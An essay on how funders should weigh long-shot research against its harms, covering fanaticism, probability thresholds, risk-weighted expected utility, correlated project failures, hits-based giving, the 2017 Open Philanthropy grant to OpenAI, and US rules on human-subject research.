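Fanaticism, which is nearly the same view as recklessness, is the claim that for any certain good, an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large good is better. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues for it. Wilkinson's opening case is a choice between spending $2,000 of charitable money on bednets that will certainly prevent one death and spending it on speculative research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Wilkinson shares the intuition that the bednets are better, but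 argues that anyone who follows it must accept something worse.

His first argument against those who reject fanaticism concerns scale. If one gamble is at least as good as another, it should presumably remain so when every outcome in both becomes twice as valuable. Those who reject fanaticism must either deny this or accept that a tiny change in probability can matter enormously. If they accept the latter, then for some two probabilities, however close together, an astronomical prize at the lower probability is no better than a barely noticeable prize at the higher one.

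His other main argument, against the view that a guaranteed modest good is at least as good as a tiny chance of a vast one, relies on uncertainty about things the choice cannot affect, such as how good life was in ancient Egypt. The total value of the world includes that uncertain value as well as whatever good the choice produces. A guaranteed modest good raises the probability that the total exceeds any particular level, but only slightly. If the uncertainty about Egypt is wide enough, the tiny chance of a vast good raises that probability more, for every level up to the size of the prize. It then gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given total, and a better chance of reaching some. A principle called stochastic dominance implies that such an option is better, and hardly anyone rejects that principle.

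Ignorance about the distant past therefore forces the opponent of fanaticism to take the long shot. Wilkinson then moves the example to the ancient Indus Valley, where archaeologists still have much to discover. The opponent could remove the uncertainty through years of study, and would conclude that the long shot was no better, whatever the study revealed. The opponent therefore prefers the long shot now while knowing that learning more would end that preference.

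Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, reply that how much risk a person should take can reasonably depend on the stakes. If so, the demand that rankings stay the same at every scale is unconvincing, since doubling all the outcomes doubles the stakes.

Kosonen objects that the principles behind the Indus Valley argument also count against fanaticism. Suppose there are two independent St Petersburg tickets, one with a small fee deducted from its winnings. A fanatic would rather have the ticket with the fee than the amount the other ticket turned out to pay, whatever that amount was. By Wilkinson's reasoning about further information, the ticket without the fee is therefore no better. But it has the same chances of the same winnings and no fee, so by stochastic dominance it is better. Since fanatics and their opponents both violate the rule about further information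 in some case, we can't use it to show that either side is right. Kosonen concludes that the paradoxes will force us to give up some principle of rationality that looks compelling.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

The obvious compromise is to maximise expected value but treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and others later proposed thresholds. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, about the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within the day, a risk he thought such men sensibly ignore. The mathematician Condorcet similarly used mortality figures to reach 1 in 144,768. Bradley Monton defends the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He considers the threshold partly a personal matter and suggests about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

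Monton's main argument is that people live only once, so nobody gets enough chances for long shots to average out. A person who keeps taking them will probably end up poor. Wilkinson finds this persuasive for decisions about one's own life but less so for moral decisions, because how well the world goes depends on gambles by countless people.

Thresholds can also give different results depending on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose a drug has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, which is above Buffon's threshold. If one lists 100 equally likely ways it could work, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance, which is below the threshold, and someone who ignores each of them will ignore the drug altogether. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that no version of the approach can avoid this problem.

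Beckstead and Thomas propose a fix called "tail discounting", which ranks outcomes from worst to best and, except to break ties, ignores the very best and very worst, up to a fixed probability at each end. The 100 ways the drug could work then count, because they are together at the top of the list and have a combined chance of 1 in 1,000. But a tiny difference in probability can still change the verdict sharply at the threshold. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it is no better than creating a single life with a probability just above it. The threshold also doesn't separate reasonable gambles from unreasonable ones, since a gamble with a 0.0011% chance of success is hardly more sensible than one with a 0.001% chance. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule of this kind leads either to verdicts much like a fanatic's or to circular preferences, and that letting the threshold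 vary with the context doesn't help.

Kosonen regards one money pump as an especially difficult challenge. A simple version uses Buffon's threshold and two tickets. One ticket saves one person for certain, and the other has a 1.5 in 10,000 chance of saving a million. That chance is above the threshold and worth 150 lives in expectation, so the second ticket is better. Now suppose the tickets are valid only if a fair coin lands heads. Before the toss, the chance of saving the million is only 0.75 in 10,000, which counts as zero, so the single-life ticket is better. If the coin lands heads, the million-life ticket is better again. Someone who starts with that ticket would therefore pay to exchange it before the toss and, after heads, pay again to get it back.

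A person who foresees this can decline the first exchange, but planning ahead doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the same person holds the single-life ticket and may swap it for free if the coin lands heads. They know they would swap, and they don't want that to happen, so they would pay to have the option taken away, even though they could keep the ticket for free by not swapping. One solution is to make a plan and stick to it, which means acting against one's preferences when the time comes.

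A group can also miss a large benefit if every member ignores probabilities below a threshold. Imagine that exactly one of 20,000 compounds cures a disease and that each of 20,000 laboratories can cheaply test a different one, with a 1 in 20,000 chance of finding the cure. If they all use Buffon's threshold, none runs the test, although together they would be certain to find the cure.

### A 1% chance is not a tiny probability

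None of this settles what to do about ordinary research. A 1% chance of success is 100 times Buffon's threshold, about 1,450 times Condorcet's and 20 trillion times Monton's. Someone could reject fanaticism, adopt any of the three thresholds and still accept the project with a 1% chance of gaining 200. The early cancer trials are even further above the thresholds, since about one drug in nine was later approved.

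Many people treat a 1% chance as if it were zero. Wilkinson cites studies in which many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, and others would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. He calls this "clearly foolish". His examples concern bad outcomes, but a small chance of a breakthrough isn't negligible either just because most similar projects fail.

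The relevant probability is the chance that the benefit happens because of this particular project. A field may have a good chance of preventing a catastrophe even if one researcher's work changes that chance by only one in a million. One in a million is below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds but far above Monton's, so the choice of threshold matters for that researcher.

### Risk aversion at ordinary odds

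Someone can take a 1% chance of benefit seriously and still think the 90% chance of harm deserves more than its proportional weight. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed the best-known theory of this attitude, risk-weighted expected utility, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She argues that a person may reasonably care about the spread of good and bad outcomes as well as their average.

To apply the theory, start with the worst outcome and add each step up from it, multiplied by a weight. The weight depends on the probability p of getting at least that far:

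score = worst outcome + sum of (each step up × r(p))

If r(p) = p, the score is the expected utility. A risk-averse person uses a function that gives less weight to improvements that may not happen, such as r(p) = p². With this function, the score equals the expected utility of the worse of two independent attempts at the same gamble.

The project has a 90% chance of losing 1, a 9% chance of no effect and a 1% chance of gaining 200. If utility equals value, the squared rule starts with the worst outcome, −1, and adds each possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability. The 10% chance of doing at least 1 better adds 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, and the 1% chance of gaining a further 200 adds 0.0001 × 200 = 0.02, for a score of −0.97. Refusing scores 0, so the rule rejects the project even though its expected value is +1.1.

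To be acceptable under this rule, the project would need a prize of more than 9,900 instead of 200, or a chance of success of about 7% instead of 1%. Squaring the probabilities is a strong form of risk aversion, since it makes a one-in-two chance of 100 worth only 25. But a much milder form also rejects the project. Raising the probabilities to the power 1.2 makes the one-in-two chance worth about 44 and gives the project a score of −0.14. At the power 1.1, the project scores +0.34. Two funders who value an even bet almost equally can therefore disagree about research with a 1% chance of success.

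Beckstead and Thomas show that risk-weighting does not avoid fanaticism, because a large enough prize can outweigh any reduced weight unless utility has a limit. If probabilities are squared, a one-in-a-million chance of a prize beats a certain good once the prize is more than a trillion times as large. Buchak's theory also gives up the full independence condition, which exposes its followers to money pumps.

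### Whose risk?

The squared rule, applied so far to the project's own gains and losses, can also be applied to outcomes for the world as a whole. Suppose the world faces a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would do 200 units of harm, and a research project would cut that chance to 9% but would certainly do 0.9 units of harm itself. Without the project, the worst outcome is −200 and there is a 90% chance of doing 200 better, so the score is −200 + 0.81 × 200 = −38. With the project, the worst outcome is −200.9 and the chance of doing 200 better is 91%, so the score is −200.9 + 0.8281 × 200, or about −35.3. The score is higher with the project, so this time the project is acceptable under the rule.

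| Choice | Expected value | Score with squared probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the first project | 0 | 0 |
| Accept the first project | +1.1 | −0.97 |
| Leave the catastrophe at 10% | −20 | −38 |
| Cut it to 9% at a cost of 0.9 | −18.9 | −35.3 |

Both projects add 1.1 in expected value. Someone using the squared rule would reject the first project but accept the second, which raises the score by 2.7, more than its gain in expected value. The second project works like insurance because it improves the worst case, to which a risk-averse person gives extra weight.

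The second project causes a certain loss of 0.9 and has a 1% chance of averting a loss of 200 that would otherwise have happened. Scored only by the difference it makes, the project comes to −0.9 + 0.0001 × 200 = −0.88, so the rule rejects it. Risk aversion about the effect of one's own action is called difference-making risk aversion. A donor who wants to be fairly sure of having done some good has this attitude. It counts against research on rare catastrophes, while risk aversion about the world as a whole can favour such research.

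The two attitudes would rank options the same way if everything else about the world were certain. They can rank options differently because other things are uncertain, and that uncertainty affects the assessment of the first project too. Suppose the value of everything else follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000 and is independent of the project. Accepting the first project then raises the squared score for the whole world by about 0.99, close to the project's expected value of 1.1, because the project adds little to the existing risk. Wilkinson reports a related argument by Christian Tarsney that our actual uncertainty about value elsewhere in the universe is wide enough for stochastic dominance to favour many long shots with chances as low as one in a billion. A risk-averse person who cares about the whole world therefore has much less reason to refuse a small project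 than the score of −0.97 suggests.

Hilary Greaves, Teruji Thomas, Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue against difference-making risk aversion in *On the Desire to Make a Difference* (2022). They take benevolence to be the wish that the world should go better, and show that it can conflict with a risk-averse desire to make a difference. For example, a research fund might face two equally likely theories, exactly one of which is true. It pays for a treatment that will save 10 people if the first theory is true, and could switch to one that will save 11 if the second is true. Switching is better for patients, because it replaces a one-in-two chance of saving 10 with a one-in-two chance of saving 11. But compared with staying put, switching saves either 10 fewer people or 11 more. The squared score of that difference is −4.75, so a fund that is risk-averse about its own effect will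 refuse to switch.

The same attitude can make a group worse off for certain. Suppose a second fund faces the opposite choice, so that switching gains 11 lives if the first theory is true and loses 10 if the second is. Both funds refuse to switch. If both had switched, one more person would have lived whichever theory was true.

A defender could answer that causing a loss is worse than failing to prevent one, and that the 10 people who die if the fund switches have a complaint that is not reflected in the total. This argument from duties not to harm may be a good reason to protect particular people, but it doesn't show that a funder should want certainty about its own contribution. Where the likely harm is wasted money, the case by Greaves and her colleagues seems much stronger to me.

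### Can risk aversion count against preventing extinction?

The catastrophe in the second example was the worst possible outcome. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024), Richard Pettigrew considers what follows if human extinction is not the worst outcome, since a long future could contain more misery than happiness. Expected value may still favour preventing extinction, because good futures seem likelier than terrible ones. But a risk-averse person gives the terrible ones more weight, and Pettigrew argues that this can reverse the conclusion. He also thinks that people who choose for others should take account of how cautious those others are.

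Suppose extinction has a value of 0, a good future 100 and a terrible one −100, and survival leads to a good future 70% of the time and a terrible one otherwise. Survival then has an expected value of +40. Squaring the probability of a good future lowers this to −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2, so survival ranks below extinction.

The reversal depends heavily on the numbers. If survival leads to a good future 90% of the time, it scores +62, and with these values its score falls below zero only when the chance of a terrible future is more than about 29%. Someone who thinks the chance is much lower than that can accept the squared rule and still want to prevent extinction, unless a terrible future would be far worse than a good one would be good. The calculation also treats survival as a single draw, but survivors can notice that things are going badly and try to change course, while extinction is final.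 Others will take the conclusion as evidence against strong risk aversion in moral decisions, or against using the theory to compare futures in which different people exist.

Even someone who accepts Pettigrew's reasoning has a strong reason to fund research that would make a long future better. In the example, cutting the chance of a terrible future from 30% to 29% raises the expected value of survival by 2 but its squared score by 2.8, which is enough for survival to score higher than extinction again.

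## What changes when a funder backs many such projects?

Someone who squares the probability of each improvement would refuse a project with a 90% chance of losing 1 and a 1% chance of gaining 200, because it scores −0.97. But the same person would accept a bundle of 100 such projects if each tackled a different problem, because the bundle scores about +5. It has a 63% chance of at least one success, and a single success outweighs the harm of all 100 projects.

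One researcher can rarely take on so many projects. Someone who completes ten of these projects in a career has a 90% chance of never seeing one succeed, while a funder that backs 300 has a 95% chance of at least one success. Large funders do work on this scale. Coefficient Giving, for example, has made more than 6,000 grants since its founding. A funder can sometimes ignore the risk of each project and go by expected value, depending on who bears the harm, whether the benefits of separate successes add up, and whether the projects tend to fail together.

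### Does repeating a good bet make it safe?

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson describes a bet he offered to colleagues. They would win $200 if a coin landed on the side they chose and lose $100 if it didn't. One colleague refused because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but said he would gladly take 100 such bets. Over 100 tosses he would lose money only if he won 33 or fewer, and the chance of that is less than one in a thousand.

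Samuelson thought this was a mistake for anyone who maximises expected utility. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth he could reach during the series. After 99 tosses he would want to skip the last one, so he must think 100 tosses worse than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 is worse than 98, and so on down to none. A loss becomes very unlikely over a long series, but the largest possible loss grows from $100 to $10,000.

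The proof depends on the colleague refusing the toss at every level of wealth within reach. Samuelson warned that someone who would accept a toss when richer might reasonably accept a long series now. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argues that accepting such a series is consistent with expected utility and quite common. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, revisits the question for people who mind a given gamble less as they get richer.

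The theorem also doesn't apply to the person who squares probabilities, since that rule departs from expected utility. That person can consistently refuse one project and accept 100, but after seeing the results of the first 99, they would want to cancel the last.

Samuelson advised making each bet smaller. If the colleague had asked for 100 tosses at $2 against $1, he would have had the same tiny chance of losing money, but could have lost at most $100. Likewise, Samuelson argues that an insurer that covers twice as many ships doubles the range of its possible losses, and reduces the risk to each of its owners only by dividing the risks among more of them.

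A foundation can spread its financial risk by splitting $100 million into 100 grants instead of staking it all on one project. This works well only if the projects are independent of each other, as coin tosses are. Splitting the money also spreads only the foundation's own financial risk. If it funds 100 drug trials, each patient still bears all of their own side effects.

### Spreading the risk over many people

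A government may be able to ignore risk even if it backs only one project. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in 1970 that, under certain conditions, it should judge a public investment by its expected return alone. Gardner (1979), in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, quotes their explanation that the government spreads the risk of each investment among a large number of people. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on pooling many investments.

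Suppose a project's return has variance V, and n taxpayers share it equally. The amount a person would pay to avoid a small risk is roughly proportional to its variance. Each share has a variance of V/n², so the total that all n people would pay is roughly proportional to n × V/n², or V/n. With a million taxpayers, that total is about a millionth of what one person would pay to avoid bearing the whole risk.

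Samuelson's tosses have to be independent of each other, whereas Arrow and Lind need the project's return to be independent of taxpayers' other income. If the project tends to fail when people are already poor, each person's share also carries a cost proportional to its covariance with that person's other income. That cost shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, so the total over n people stays the same however large n is. Foldes and Rees, in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (1977), consider independence unrealistic for many investments, such as infrastructure, whose returns rise and fall with national income.

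Taxes can make a project's effect on someone's disposable income depend on how much that person earns, even if the project's total return is unrelated to incomes. For example, if the government uses the project's profits to cut the income tax rate, people with higher incomes gain more. Foldes and Rees conclude that the theorem applies only in "extremely restricted" circumstances.

Two of their other objections matter more for research. The theorem assumes that each person's share becomes negligible as the population grows. That assumption fails for public goods, which everyone enjoys in full, and for benefits or costs that fall on a small group. Arrow and Lind avoided the problem in their formal argument by assuming that the government taxes away all benefits and compensates all losses, which they admitted was unrealistic.

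Wasted grant money fits the theorem well. If a $1 million grant achieves nothing, 50 million taxpayers lose two cents each. The side effects of an early cancer trial don't fit, because they fall on a few dozen patients and can't be shared out. A speed-up in dangerous AI wouldn't fit either, because everyone would be exposed to the full added risk, however large the population. So the theorem gives a government good reason to be relaxed about losing money on research, but not about either of these harms.

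### When a problem needs solving only once

The bundle of 100 projects did well partly because a second success was worth as much as the first. If all the projects aim to solve the same problem, the first success may deliver nearly all the benefit, while each further project still does its own harm.

Suppose N independent projects each have a chance q of solving the problem. The chance that they all fail is (1 − q)^N, so the expected value of the whole programme is:

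total value = B(1 − (1 − q)^N) − Nph

With a 1% chance of success, a benefit of 200 and an expected harm of 0.9 per project, this gives:

| Number of projects | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.0 | 0.9 | +1.1 |
| 20 | 18% | 36.4 | 18.0 | +18.4 |
| 80 | 55% | 110.5 | 72.0 | +38.5 |
| 120 | 70% | 140.1 | 108.0 | +32.1 |
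| 189 | 85% | 170.1 | 170.1 | 0.0 |
| 300 | 95% | 190.2 | 270.0 | −79.8 |

Expected net benefit is highest with 80 projects, and even then there is a 45% chance that none succeeds. From 189 projects on, the programme's expected harm exceeds its expected benefit, although each project would be worth doing on its own. A funder that wanted to be 95% sure of a solution would need about 300 projects, well past that threshold.

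The best number of projects depends on what one more would add. Another project helps only if all the others fail, so after n projects the next one has an expected benefit of qB(1 − q)^n, which has to exceed ph. The 80th project adds 0.904, just above ph, while the 81st adds 0.895, which is below it. Here n includes every attempt at the problem, whoever pays for it. If other funders already support 80 such projects, another funder should support none, though funders may not know about each other's plans.

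This also makes errors in q more serious. If the true chance of success is 0.5% instead of 1%, a single project still has an expected value of +0.1, but the best number of projects to back falls to 22. A funder that backs 80 because it believes the chance is 1% has an expected value of −5.9. Reviewing the grants one by one would not reveal the mistake, since each would be worth funding alone.

In practice a second solution usually has some value. A second drug may help patients who can't tolerate the first, and a second way of making AI systems safe is useful if the first has a hidden flaw. The more such backups are worth, the more projects a funder should support. At the other extreme, if every success solves a separate problem of equal importance, the values add up. A programme of 1,000 projects then has an expected value of +1,100 and only about a 3% chance of doing more harm than good.

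Harms can also overlap. If several projects would publish the same dangerous technique, most of the harm comes from whichever publishes first. The formula adds the full ph for each project, so it overstates the total harm in such cases.

The funder can also avoid much of the harm by backing one project at a time and stopping at the first success. It will then need 100 projects on average, with an expected harm of 90 for a benefit of 200. The expected value is +110, almost three times that of the best simultaneous programme. There is no limit on the number of projects in this case, because each new project starts with the problem still unsolved and has the same 1% chance of solving it.

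But if each project takes two years, the search will take 200 years on average. Batches of 20 are a good compromise. They have an expected value of about +101 and need between five and six rounds on average, or roughly 11 years. Whether the wait is acceptable depends on how much the benefit shrinks with delay. The funder also has to be able to recognise a success. A drug trial can often provide a clear answer within a few years, but a method for controlling AI systems more capable than today's may look successful long before anyone can test it properly.

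### What correlated failures change

The calculation so far assumes that the projects succeed or fail independently. But projects in the same field often share an assumption, and if it is false, they all fail.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is true. If it is, each project has a 10% chance of success, and if it isn't, none can succeed. Each project on its own still has a 1% chance, so a reviewer of a single proposal would notice no difference. For the programme the difference is large:

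| Number of projects | Chance of success, independent | Chance of success, shared assumption | Total value, independent | Total value, shared assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.7% | 5.7% | +8.3 | +4.2 |
| 20 | 18.2% | 8.8% | +18.4 | −0.4 |
| 80 | 55.2% | 10.0% | +38.5 | −52.0 |

In this case, where the projects' outcomes are not independent, the best number to back falls from 80 to eight, and the programme becomes harmful at 20. The chance of success never exceeds 10%, however many projects the funder backs. A funder that wrongly assumed independence and backed 80 projects would expect a gain of 38.5, but the true expected value would be a loss of 52.

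If the funder runs the projects one at a time, each failure makes the assumption less likely to be true. After nine failures in a row, the next project's chance of success is about 0.41%, below the break-even probability of 0.45%, so the funder should stop. If the projects were independent and of known quality, these failures would give it no reason to stop.

A funder can improve the chance of at least one success by spreading its projects over different approaches. Ten projects that share one assumption have a 6.5% chance of producing a success, while ten that rely on unrelated assumptions have a 9.6% chance, with the same expected harm. Delaney and colleagues recommend something similar for AI safety, where they want outside funders to back different approaches from the AI companies. Of the 80 company papers they collected, one dealt with model organisms of misalignment, which are deliberately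 built examples of deceptive or otherwise worrying AI behaviour. None dealt specifically with risks from interactions between AI systems. A funder that backed either topic would be less likely to fail for the same reasons as the companies, although a topic may be neglected because it is unpromising.

Correlation between harms matters to a risk-averse funder, even though it doesn't change the expected total. Expected harms add up whether or not they occur together. But if 80 projects all rely on the same mistaken belief that their side effects are harmless, the worst outcome is much worse than 80 separate misjudgements would usually produce.

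### What studies of risky funding have found

The case for tolerating many failures assumes that a few successes produce most of the value. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, tested this with eight datasets on inventions and innovations from companies and universities. In each dataset, the most valuable 10% accounted for 48% to 93% of total returns. They concluded that nobody should judge a technology programme by its number of failures. They also found the returns so uneven that even a large portfolio leaves a lot of risk, because a programme can easily miss the handful of projects that produce most of the value.

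Tolerance of failure may also lead scientists to do different work. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists supported by two American funders. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, gives its investigators long appointments and tolerates early failures. The government's National Institutes of Health (NIH) has shorter review cycles and expects scientists to deliver what they proposed. For comparison, the study used NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers, and weighted them to resemble the Hughes investigators.

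In an early version of the paper, the Hughes appointment raised a scientist's total output by an estimated 39% and the number of articles in the top 1% of citations by 96%. Hughes investigators also had more flops, articles cited less than anything they had published before the appointment. One would expect both more hits and more flops if the scientists were taking more risks. But the appointment also brings money and prestige, and weighting can't remove every difference between the groups, so tolerance of failure may not explain all of the results.

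Reviewers can make it hard for risky proposals to reach that stage. In an experiment reported in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau et al., 2016), 142 researchers each scored 15 randomly assigned medical research proposals. They gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to those close to their own expertise. The novel proposals may have been worse on average, so this doesn't prove that the reviewers were wrong.

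Discussion can make reviewers more cautious. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments in which 369 evaluators could revise their scores after seeing scores attributed to others. Evaluators lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. A proposal that a few reviewers love and others dislike will therefore tend to lose support, although it may be the kind a funder looking for rare successes wants.

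Even a programme designed for risky research can favour safer applicants. The European Research Council was set up to support "high-risk/high-gain" work. In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, Veugelers, Stephan and Wang (2022) measured risk by the novelty of applicants' past publications. Applicants with a record of highly novel work were less likely to win a grant, even if they had also written very highly cited papers. This was especially true of applicants early in their careers.

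These studies support more adventurous funding when failure means wasted money or a paper nobody cites. They don't measure harm to patients, the public or anyone else outside the project. A highly cited paper counts as a success whatever people later do with its results. The studies provide evidence about q and B but almost none about ph, so a funder can't use them to decide how many projects with harmful side effects to support.

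### Hits-based giving

Karnofsky set out a philanthropic version of this approach in 2016, when he led Open Philanthropy. He wrote that the funder was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. Besides the contraceptive pill, he cited the Rockefeller Foundation's research on agricultural productivity in poor countries. Many people credit that research with starting the Green Revolution, which by some accounts saved over a billion people from starvation. He also cited donors who spent decades building the conservative legal movement in the United States.

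The examples may suffer from survivorship bias, as Karnofsky acknowledges, because people remember the hits and forget the failures. He replies that they don't come from a huge pool, since the philanthropists involved would have been on a fairly short list of the most prominent people interested in their issues. That reduces the concern a little, but we still don't know the success rate. He also says he chose the examples for the size of their effects, whether or not those effects were good, so they support this kind of giving less strongly if some of the effects were harmful.

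Karnofsky also rejects several rules that he considers sensible elsewhere. The funder doesn't require strong evidence before making a grant, defer to expert opinion, or avoid controversy. It doesn't expect to justify every decision fully in writing, because that expectation might lead staff to avoid good grants that are hard to explain. He wants few people to make each decision because he thinks a compromise among many is unlikely to produce anything extraordinary.

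These are reasonable policies for a donor who risks only their own money. They are harder to defend when outsiders bear the harm, because strong evidence, expert opinion and a wider group of decision-makers can also reveal side effects. Karnofsky still wants staff to look for the best counter-arguments and to consult people without a conflict of interest. He also rules out deception and coercion, however good the cause.

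His main safeguard against harm is to ask how much damage a project could do in the worst plausible case. The answer determines how cautious to be and how much effort to put into possible objections before going ahead. This works well for rare disasters but never stops likely small harms. After 189 grants like those in the example above, all aimed at the same problem, the combined harm may outweigh the benefit, and a funder would notice only if it also kept a running total.

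When asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast about grants with negative effects, Karnofsky said the funder tries to be somewhat conservative about such grants. For big decisions, it investigates the possible downsides until further work would add little. If the benefits still seem larger, it usually goes ahead. He considers it irresponsible to enter a field on a mistaken theory that a little more research would have corrected. But he says the goal isn't to avoid all harm, because every action has unintended side effects.

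### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

The funder's best-known test of this policy is a grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit less than two years old. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains the decision to recommend $30 million over three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership and said the case for the grant depended on the chance to influence OpenAI's approach.

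Open Philanthropy argued that a few companies at the forefront of AI would have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk, especially if very powerful AI arrived within 20 years. It thought close involvement with one of these companies could lead to more safety research there and make such work more respectable elsewhere. The involvement would also help Open Philanthropy understand the field and respond to events it couldn't predict. It said it was willing to invest a lot for "a relatively small chance of very large impact".

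Open Philanthropy named some risks. OpenAI had at first emphasised distributing AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought it might prove safer to keep some breakthroughs secure. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement on this, but expected that other disagreements might arise. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

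In its published case for the grant, Open Philanthropy doesn't count faster AI progress as a harm, although it says that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art. It discusses q and B at length but leaves out this part of ph. Open Philanthropy did say that its full thinking on the size of the grant would be prohibitively difficult to communicate, so its staff may have considered this harm privately.

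In the podcast interview, Karnofsky agreed that faster AI progress is bad, all else being equal, but he didn't accept that OpenAI had been a negative force overall. He thought it had set some important precedents and was probably more concerned about the risks of advanced AI than whatever company would have taken its place. He also wanted people to judge the grant separately from OpenAI as a whole, because much of the grant's purpose was to secure a role in early decisions.

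How much harm the grant did depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. Defenders point out that OpenAI already existed and had other backers, so it would most likely have raised its next round sooner. They argue that the grant therefore hardly accelerated anything and may have delayed the move to a for-profit structure. Critics reply that research at the forefront of AI is unpredictable, and that an extra $30 million paid for more attempts at a result that would impress investors. Both sides may be partly right. But if OpenAI could easily have raised the money elsewhere, it had less reason to let this donor influence it, so the grant's benefit may have been small too.

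The benefit was also less certain than the harm. OpenAI could spend the money on research whether or not the partnership achieved anything, but the hoped-for influence depended on the funder keeping a voice on the board and on the board keeping control of the company. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year Dario and Daniela Amodei co-founded a rival, Anthropic. People who know what he achieved on the board may be unable to discuss it, and few outsiders can judge how much difference one board member made.

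Backing many projects offers only limited reassurance in this case. A funder can make thousands of grants, but very few give it a seat on the board of a leading AI company, so it can't rely on many similar attempts to make up for one that goes wrong. The outcomes of such attempts would also be correlated, because the same commercial pressures could defeat a safety-minded director at any of these companies.

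We can't tell from OpenAI's later history whether the grant was a good bet in 2017, but the plan for evaluating it is easier to criticise. Open Philanthropy intended to ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still a leading AI group, and whether the two organisations' leaders still agreed on the main risks. It could also have asked how much sooner OpenAI's most important results had arrived because of the money. Even a rough answer would have let it weigh a harm against the influence it gained.

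## Which harms may an experiment impose on people?

A funder can reduce its own risk by backing many trials, but this doesn't make any patient's side effects milder. Research ethics starts from the people who bear such harms. A study with a high expected value can still be unethical if the participants never agreed to it, if the researchers picked people who couldn't refuse, or if a more careful design would have spared them the harm.

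Suppose researchers infect 30 people with a mild illness to learn how it spreads. The 30 could be informed volunteers, or prisoners who think they are getting a vitamin injection. If the illness is equally mild in both groups, the immediate harms and benefits are the same. Someone who judges experiments by expected value can object that experiments on deceived prisoners destroy trust in medicine, but that objection no longer applies if nobody ever finds out, whereas in research ethics the secrecy makes the experiment worse.

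### What the US Common Rule requires

The Common Rule is the main US regulation on federally supported research with human participants. Under it, an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that reviews such research, may approve a study only if it meets every one of the rule's conditions. *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires researchers to minimise risks, for example by using procedures that participants are already undergoing for their own treatment. The remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to any benefits expected for the participants and to the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. Other conditions require informed consent and fair selection of participants.

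The second condition resembles the test qB > ph, but the regulation doesn't specify how to weigh a participant's nausea against a future patient's life. The first condition is stricter than the test. If a study has an expected benefit of 2 and an expected harm of 0.9, and a simple redesign would cut the harm to 0.5 without losing any knowledge, the board should refuse the original version even though it passes the test.

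The rule also limits which effects the board may count. Under the full wording, quoted by Michigan State University, boards should leave out the risks of treatment that participants would receive anyway, which is the counterfactual comparison again. They also should not treat the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge, such as effects on public policy, as research risks, although the importance of the knowledge still counts in the study's favour. For an AI safety study that might speed up AI development, a board following this wording would count the hoped-for knowledge as a benefit but not count the possible speed-up as a risk. An IRB's approval is therefore poor evidence that a project is good for the world. There are still good reasons for the limit, since an IRB has no special skill at forecasting social change and could otherwise block research whose conclusions it disliked.

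Consent is usually necessary but not sufficient. Even if every participant volunteers, the board must find the risks reasonable, partly because volunteers can misunderstand what they are joining. Boards can waive consent in some cases, but the general waiver covers only research of minimal risk. eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* defines this as risk no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. A harm can be almost certain and still count as minimal, such as the bruise from a blood test. The researchers must also show that they couldn't practicably do the study without the waiver and that it won't adversely affect the participants' rights and welfare.

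Fair selection became a central principle after the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service followed hundreds of Black men with syphilis from 1932 to 1972, deceived them about their condition and left them without effective treatment. The principle forbids choosing people because they are poor, imprisoned or easy to mislead. It also counts against excluding people without good reason. If nobody tests a drug in children, doctors have to guess the dose for a child.

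### Judging a study part by part

Boards usually have to assess a bundle of procedures, some meant to help the participant and some only to collect data. Suppose a trial offers a drug that benefits participants by 10 units, but also requires a spinal tap that harms them by 3 units and yields knowledge worth 1. The trial's net value is +8, so it would pass a test that only required a positive total. Without the tap, its value would be +10, so anyone maximising expected value would drop the tap if they noticed that they could.

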